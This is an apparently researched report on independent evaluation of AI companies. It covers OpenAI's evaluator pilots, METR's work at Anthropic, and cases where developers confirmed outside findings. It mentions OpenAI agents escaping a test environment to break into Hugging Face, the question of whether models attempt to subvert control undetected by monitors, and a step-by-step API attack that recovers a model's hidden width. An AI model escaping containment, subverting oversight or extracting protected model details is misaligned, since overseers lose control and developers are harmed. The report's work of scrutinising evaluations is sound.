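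| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning text, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Transcluce controls the report, apart from redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
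| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Under its terms, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

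If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits what the public can learn from the pilot. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives its users more often than the released ones do, the committee will find out, but the public report will not include the finding. A good result in the public report is therefore evidence about released models only.

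### Four claims about subversion

Apollo's pilot begins with claims that evidence could contradict, which makes it easier to judge. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

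The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring catches a share *d* of all attempts, and Apollo finds none in the records. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of attempts is about 3/*d*. This is about 3 attempts if monitoring catches 90% of them, but 30 if it catches 10%. Apollo therefore needs a good estimate of *d* before it can conclude much from a clean record.

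Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which employee statements Apollo can publish. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

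OpenAI set out its expectations for assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include giving a developer time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw that an attacker could use, but by the time readers see the report, the system it describes may no longer exist.

According to METR's *Updates* page, in an earlier exercise one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They did not publish their findings until October, and those findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

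### Sam Altman's pledge

On 12 September, after Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

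Apollo's terms restrict even its conversations. OpenAI keeps a list of approved employees, and if anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would probably go elsewhere.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement does not mention what Altman said on 12 September.

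OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can also request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

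The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and an employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI's reply is more convincing as a defence of the pilots' usefulness, because Apollo can examine training records that no outside customer could obtain, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

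### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

METR had already worked under much narrower terms at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in August. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation and summarise its terms:

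- Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices.
- They and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions, and the investigation covered only those.
- The researchers could not send queries to the main model involved.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

Three people working eight hours a day have about 144 working hours in six days. The auditors in the UK institute's sandbagging game had 160 hours for the first phase and classified only one of five models correctly. Reconstructing a known incident is a different and probably easier task, but the comparison shows how little time METR had to follow up unexpected evidence.

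Investigators can use an incident's records to establish what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. Without the model, they cannot measure how often it would do the same thing again. A single incident is compatible with a rate of one in ten such situations or one in a million. With access to the model, investigators could recreate the situation repeatedly, and if the behaviour did not appear in 300 runs, they could put its rate below about 1%. They could also change the agents' instructions or tools to see which mattered. The UK institute reran its own test after the Mythos 5 attacks and found that the behaviour was frequent.

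METR had outlined in July which questions a thorough investigation should answer, what access it might need and how investigators should share the findings. No law guarantees that access, so METR could enter OpenAI's offices only on terms that OpenAI accepted. According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face incident did not even trigger a mandatory report under California's SB 53, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk.

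### What METR saw at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 1,100 working hours, more than seven times as many as in the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

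METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that the scores covered unreleased models, and that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models. This was almost entirely outside-the-box access, based on the company's records and staff. METR found the access better than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

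METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could date models by their internal use and include ones the company never released. An outsider who saw only product launches could not have made the same measurement.

### The estimate of 1.9

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

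acceleration = rate of increase after October 2025 / earlier rate of increase.

If the index had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's main estimate was also 1.9, which means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The table shows how the estimate varies.

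| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from varying the choice of models and the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would think the data ruled out an acceleration of 1.1.

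The estimate also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, the later increase looks larger than it should. If its normal rate was a third higher than the rate measured then, the acceleration would be 1.9 divided by 1.33, or about 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for getting 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Further improvement is also hard to measure because Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many benchmarks.

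AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim compares late 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, and covers performance on well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer. METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain, and not everyone on its team agreed on the figure of two.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

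METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the earlier rate and everything else 0.2 times, so progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the rate actually rose to only 1.3 times its earlier level, AI would have added 0.24 times the earlier rate.

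The people METR interviewed explained the speed-up differently. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff described early signs that this might change.

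In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason, since programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged whether AI was helping them. But even if the polls were accurate, they would not contradict METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a new model 12 times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the overall speed-up is only about 1.85 times.

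### Anthropic's response and its threshold

In a post that Brinsa quotes from an AP report, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

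Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

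The filing therefore supports METR's general conclusion without confirming its estimate. METR had written that the models in use in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic could disagree with that while accepting that it would soon need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's statement is still stronger evidence than a blog post would be, because a company that misleads investors in a securities filing faces legal consequences.

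### How to report redacted evidence

METR opens each of its November publications by stating what redaction rights Anthropic had, whether METR may disclose that Anthropic used them, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. For the acceleration assessment, METR also quotes Anthropic's reason for redacting, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

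METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods rather than computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even redactions made for commercial reasons can mislead readers. A research method that works unusually well is both a trade secret and evidence of acceleration, so removing it could make the published case for a high estimate look too weak. Removing details of a bottleneck could make that case look too strong, and readers cannot tell which effect was larger.

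For each important redaction, an evaluator should say whether it changed the conclusion and whether the remaining evidence still supports that conclusion. Suppose a company removes three of the five pieces of evidence behind a conclusion. The evaluator has seen all five and can truthfully write that the redactions did not change the conclusion, but readers also need to know whether the remaining two would support it by themselves. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may explain both how redactions affect its conclusions and how they affect readers' ability to assess them.

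A public report can also omit evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February report, but that report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

Standard forms would make such differences easier to notice. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Staufer and colleagues proposed a similar idea, audit cards, for evaluations in general. Each card records the level and type of access behind a result, so readers can see whether two evaluations with the same conclusion had the same opportunity to find a problem.

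A useful record of conditions also includes planned work that was not done. Midway through the acceleration assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, and METR had not reached a conclusion. By disclosing the change, METR kept readers from assuming that someone had checked the division and found nothing wrong.

### Access and independence

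Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank supervisor, by contrast, does not need the bank's permission.

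Some of this criticism proved too strong. In November, METR published a finding that was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own public wording in August, and it reported both the redactions and the dropped check. METR also does not depend on Anthropic's money. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

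But the same assessment supports Gyges's point about ties and authority. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a pressure it had already acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report.

Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access to many outside auditors with less access and more independence. To use invented numbers, if an outside auditor had a 20% chance of finding a serious problem and a 95% chance of reporting it once found, the public would learn about it 19% of the time. If an embedded evaluator had an 80% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of being able to report it, the public would learn about it 40% of the time. Embedding would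 be worse only if the chance of reporting fell below about 24%.

If either evaluator reported nothing, that would still be weak evidence that the system has no serious problem. Assuming no false alarms, a 10% prior probability of a serious problem falls to 8.3% when the outside auditor reports nothing and to 6.3% when the embedded evaluator reports nothing. If both report nothing and their chances of success are independent, it falls to about 5%. Better access helps much less when readers do not know whether the evaluator could have published bad news.

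Embedding can also reduce the risk of leaks, since sensitive files can stay on the developer's equipment. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but developers have reason to be careful about sending more of it to outside organisations.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that access does not replace expertise or tests that other people can repeat, EconoTimes reported. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data at Anthropic. But if an embedded evaluator finds that a released model behaves badly under certain conditions, the evaluator can publish the prompts and settings so that outsiders with ordinary accounts can try to reproduce the result.

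## When developers later confirmed or contradicted outside findings

Outside evaluators rarely learn whether they were right, but developers occasionally check an outside finding against their own records and report the result. Developers responded publicly in six well-known cases from 2021 to 2025. They confirmed four of the findings, at least in part, and the other two led to disputes.

### The width of OpenAI's models

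In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the hidden width of five OpenAI models by querying the API. The hidden width, which OpenAI had not disclosed, is how many numbers a model's last internal layer uses to represent the text so far. It often indicates the size of the whole model.

Before a model writes a token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers, where *h* is the hidden width, by a fixed table of weights, *W*:

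scores = *W* × internal numbers.

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is usually only a few thousand. Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of *W*. If *h* were 3, you could construct the scores from any prompt by adding multiples of the scores from three varied prompts. The rank is the largest number of lists of which none can be constructed from the others, and it equals *h* if the prompts are varied enough.

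The researchers measured it in three steps:

1. Send more than *h* random prompts and recover the full list of scores for each.
2. Stack the lists into one large table and calculate its singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each independent direction.
3. Look for a sudden drop. The values after it are not quite zero, because computers round numbers, but they are far smaller. The number of values before the drop is the width.

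The first step was the hardest, because OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But customers could add a bias to the score of any token they chose. The researchers used a large bias, *B*, to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely. For each pushed token *i* and the top token *R*,

score(*i*) − score(*R*) = log *p*(*i*) − log *p*(*R*) − *B*,

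where *p* is the probability that the API returned. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every score relative to the top one, which is all the method needs.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open-weight models with known widths. For five of them, its estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The researchers then found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed that these widths, and those found for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. Finding a width cost between $1 and $800.

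No other outside finding about a closed model has been confirmed so exactly. Five exact matches are very unlikely to be luck, even though model widths are often powers of two and someone might have guessed 1,024 or 2,048. Readers can test the method on open models, but the paper is their only source for OpenAI's confirmation, and one of its authors worked at OpenAI. They also can't repeat the measurement in the same way, because OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers showed how a developer could fake the result, by adding meaningless dimensions to GPT-2 Small so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024.

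### The energy used by a ChatGPT query

In early 2025, a widely repeated estimate put the energy use of a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* arrived at about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o. OpenAI had published neither the model's size nor its electricity use, so Epoch AI built its estimate from assumptions:

- GPT-4o uses 100 billion weights for each token, and each weight requires two calculations.
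- A typical answer has 500 tokens, which brings the total to 100 trillion calculations.
- OpenAI runs the model on Nvidia H100 chips at 10% of their maximum speed, so an answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
- Each chip, with its share of the server and the data centre, draws 70% of a maximum of 1,500 watts, or 1,050 watts.

One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.29 watt-hours. Epoch AI thought other reasonable assumptions could give anything from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

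On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is 13% above Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours. The close match was partly luck. If the true figure had been equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 4 watt-hours on a logarithmic scale, it would have come within 13% of the estimate only about 7% of the time.

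The match also does not confirm the individual assumptions, because errors in them can cancel out. Epoch AI deliberately assumed long answers, although answers in a large dataset of chatbot conversations averaged only 261 tokens. With 261 tokens and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been about 0.15 watt-hours. If Epoch AI had also assumed that the chips ran at 5% of their maximum speed instead of 10%, the estimate would have returned to about 0.3 watt-hours.

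Epoch AI had described its estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per query as pessimistic and thought many queries used much less, yet Altman's figure was higher. One possible reason is that his average included some queries that used unusually large amounts of energy. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a 10,000-token document attached would use about 2.5 watt-hours. If 94% of queries used 0.2 watt-hours and 6% used 2.5, the average would be 0.34, even though most queries would use less than 0.3.

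Altman's post did not define an average query, so nobody can tell whether this explanation is right. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a number but noted that much information was missing. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, objected that nobody could properly engage with a number a chief executive gave without context. Google later reported that the median text query to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. It also said that the figure had been 33 times higher a year earlier, or about 8 watt-hours, which suggests that the date of an estimate matters too.

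Altman's figure is good evidence against the old estimate of 3 watt-hours if he was truthful, but OpenAI had an interest in reporting a low number. Epoch AI has since published a figure of about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it does not contradict either earlier figure.

### Claude's "soul document"

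Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked the model for its system prompt. Some of the answers included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss knew that Claude models sometimes invent parts of their system prompts, and at first suspected that this had happened here. But when he regenerated the response 10 times, the only difference was one missing parenthesis, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that the text Weiss eventually reconstructed was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's character and values.

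Repetition is good evidence of memorised text if the model's answers normally vary, because an invented document would probably come out differently each time. It is weak evidence if the temperature is close to zero, because the model would repeat an invention almost as faithfully as memorised text. Longer repeated passages are stronger evidence, because a model that might repeatedly invent the same sentence is much less likely to do so for thousands of words. Even so, Willison did not write about the document until Anthropic had confirmed it.

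Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. Weiss could not have established either fact alone. Askell's confirmation did not establish that every sentence in the text was accurate.

Outsiders could partly check Askell's statement in January 2026, when Anthropic published a document it called Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) notes that the published text has over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as Weiss's reconstruction. Passages that appear in both are strong evidence that Weiss recovered real text, because the model produced them before Anthropic published the document. But a passage that appears only in the reconstruction could be something the model made up or something Anthropic removed when it revised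 the document.

### Complaints about Claude in 2025

The reports of worse answers from Claude in August 2025 came from ordinary users, who mostly compared new answers with their memory of old ones, an unreliable basis for comparison. Users had made similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, and sceptics suggested then that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. Complaints can therefore surge even when the model hasn't changed.

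In this case, the three infrastructure bugs described earlier had affected the models. Anthropic said in its first detailed acknowledgement, quoted by Willison (2025) on 9 September, that one bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them from 29 August. It said a second bug had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. It published its post-mortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), on 17 September.

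The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* attributes the 16% peak in affected Sonnet 4 requests to the routing error and says it covered a single hour on 31 August. The phrase "a small percentage" may have been accurate for the whole month, but customers could not infer the peak from it.

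Anthropic took weeks to notice the problem even with the logs, and a careful outside evaluator could have missed one of this size. If 5% of a model's answers are normally bad, and a bug raises this to 15% for the 16% of requests it affects, the overall rate rises only to 6.6%. The evaluator would need about 3,300 independent requests from before the bug appeared and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

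Anthropic confirmed the users' observation but denied deliberately reducing quality. An outsider who had saved answers from July could have checked whether quality fell and recovered on the dates Anthropic gave. Anthropic's claim that it never lowers quality in response to demand is much harder to check, because the claim covers every day of the service and the evidence is in Anthropic's serving records.

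### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered through its API. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports the first results, in which the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

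All 500 numbers were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that a model could therefore score 100% by always answering yes. It repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". It concluded that the model's usual answer had changed but that neither version could do the task. The March version often listed the possible divisors and rejected them all without doing the divisions.

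Chen and colleagues published a revised paper in October that used 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%, but the results by type of number suggest that the drop was not a real loss of ability. The last row of the table shows the average score expected from a very simple rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise.

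| | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Last-digit rule | 100% | 67.4% | 83.7% |

Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the 16,907 between 1,000 and 20,000, of which 11,401 are even or end in 5. The last-digit rule therefore does about as well as the March version of GPT-4. The critics left out every composite with a factor below 30, so the rule would have scored zero on their composites. This explains how the March version could do well on one set and badly on the other. It does not prove that the model used the rule, but a score of 84% is no evidence that the model could do anything harder than check the last digit.

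The change in behavior was real and mattered to users. When prompted to think step by step, the March version did so and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. The instruction made almost no difference to the June version, which usually just answered "No".

The test of GPT-4's programming had a similar flaw. The share of answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10% on 50 problems, but the June version had started to add text around its code. The researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct, so a user who copied only the code might have noticed no decline.

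OpenAI did not give its own figure for the prime-number test. Its developer relations lead, Logan Kilpatrick, said the team knew of the reported regressions and was looking into them, according to K-12 Dive. On 20 July, OpenAI updated its *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) to say that most of its measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also kept the March version available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned.

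OpenAI therefore accepted the general claim that an update could make a model worse at some tasks, while the critics refuted the stronger claim that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability. Outsiders could settle most of the dispute without OpenAI's help because the two versions had fixed names and Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' answers. If OpenAI had replaced the March version without keeping a copy online, the critics could not have tested it on composite numbers.

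### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it added a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, and random guessing would score 0.5.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, including 2,552 with sepsis. Using only scores from before the sepsis began, they found an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval, 0.62 to 0.64). At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

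The researchers could check Epic's claim against what happened to the patients because the hospital had those records. Most evaluators of closed systems lack this advantage. The researchers still needed a rule for deciding from the records who had sepsis and when it started, and much of the dispute was about that rule.

Epic made three objections, which Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports:

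- **The threshold was low.** Epic said that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but it would also make the model miss more than 67% of cases. The AUC summarises performance at every threshold, so this objection does not explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.
- **The analysis left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.** Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the first version as having static coefficients. Hospitals could therefore probably tune the alerts but not the way the model ranked patients, on which the AUC depends.
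- **The model was not secret.** Epic said that customers could see the full formula, its inputs and its accuracy measurements. This is a fair point about transparency, but it does not make the predictions more accurate.

Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a sign that the model added little, since they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The hospital would have had about 38 alerts for every such patient identified.

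The two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently, which explains more of the gap between their results than Epic's objections do. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic had used billing codes. Tech Brew (2021) reports that the company trained the model to predict when doctors would bill for treating sepsis, which may not match when symptoms first appear.

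A later study at the same university measured how the model's accuracy changed with the timing of its predictions. The model was correct 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model's first version used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Such a score may accurately predict whether a patient will be billed for sepsis, but it doesn't give doctors an early warning.

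The model's measured accuracy also depends on the hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of Epic's model at four health systems. With one definition of sepsis, the AUC of the first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures and Michigan's could therefore both be accurate for the places where they were measured, but neither should be treated as the model's accuracy in hospitals generally.

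Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which addressed many of the criticisms and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. An outside team with the same lead author as the 2021 evaluation found 0.82 to 0.92, largely confirming Epic's claim. But Epic gave the researchers its figures in a video meeting, and on its advice they excluded patients who had no blood count and met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

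Even this version's score depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range is three times as wide as the one Epic reported.

### What the confirmations have in common

The table compares what the developers' statements established and whether outsiders could check them.

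| Case | What the developer confirmed | Precision | Could outsiders check the statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of OpenAI's models | The width of five models | Exact | No, though they could test the method on open models |
| Energy per ChatGPT query | An average for all queries | Within 13%, but with "average" undefined | No |
| Claude's soul document | The document existed and Anthropic trained on it | Existence and use, not the exact wording | Partly, after Anthropic published a later text |
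| Worse answers from Claude | Three faults lowered quality | Dates and affected models | The dates, with saved answers; not the denial of deliberate reductions |
| Changes in GPT-4 | Some tasks may get worse | No figure | Yes, while both versions were available |
| Epic's sepsis model | Nothing in 2021 | Not applicable | Yes, by hospitals with patient records |

Developers gave the clearest confirmations for facts with only one right answer, such as a model's width or whether a document exists. For example, OpenAI admitted that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data. An average or an accuracy score depends on what the evaluator counts, so two honest parties can publish different numbers. OpenAI and Epoch AI similarly reported different FrontierMath scores for o3 because they had tested different configurations.

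Outsiders were better at noticing changes than at explaining them. Claude's users were right that its answers had become worse, and Chen and colleagues were right that GPT-4 had changed. There was much less support for the popular explanations, which were deliberate cost-cutting for Claude and lost ability for GPT-4. Someone outside the company can observe a change in a model's answers, but the cause usually lies in server settings or training decisions that they can't see.

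The most precise confirmation was also one of the hardest to check, because readers have only the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them. In the two disputes, by contrast, outsiders could do most of the checking themselves. A developer's agreement therefore adds the most when nobody else has the ground truth, but readers then have to rely on the developer's honesty. Even a true statement can leave out something important, as when Anthropic wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" about an acceleration that was 1.97 by one of its indicators.

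### Why the cases do not give a success rate

Developers confirmed outside findings in four of the six cases, but this two-thirds rate is not a reliable estimate of how often outside evaluators are right. The cases are not a random sample because developers choose which findings to answer, and a larger collection would not remove this selection effect. Even if the six were a random sample of all outside findings, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 96%.

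Suppose that developers never confirm a wrong finding or reject a right one, but often say nothing. Then

share of answered findings that are right = *a* × *c* / [*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *r*],

where *a* is the share of all findings that are right, *c* is the chance that a developer publicly confirms a right one, and *r* is the chance that it publicly rejects a wrong one.

Outside evaluators who are right 60% of the time can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which findings developers answer. If developers confirm 30% of the right findings and reject 10% of the wrong ones, 82% of the answered findings will be right. If developers instead confirm 5% of the right findings and reject half of the wrong ones, the figure will be 13%. In the first example, developers would answer 22 findings out of 100, confirming 18 and rejecting 4. A reader who knew only this could conclude only that outsiders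 were right between 18% and 96% of the time, because the 78 unanswered findings could all be wrong or all be right.

Selection can start before the research does, when permission determines which models are tested. Carlini and colleagues tested those five models because they were the only production models they had advance permission to test. OpenAI then let them publish the widths of the three older models, which it had withdrawn, but not the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Readers know that OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 Turbo results only because the researchers noted that those were also correct.

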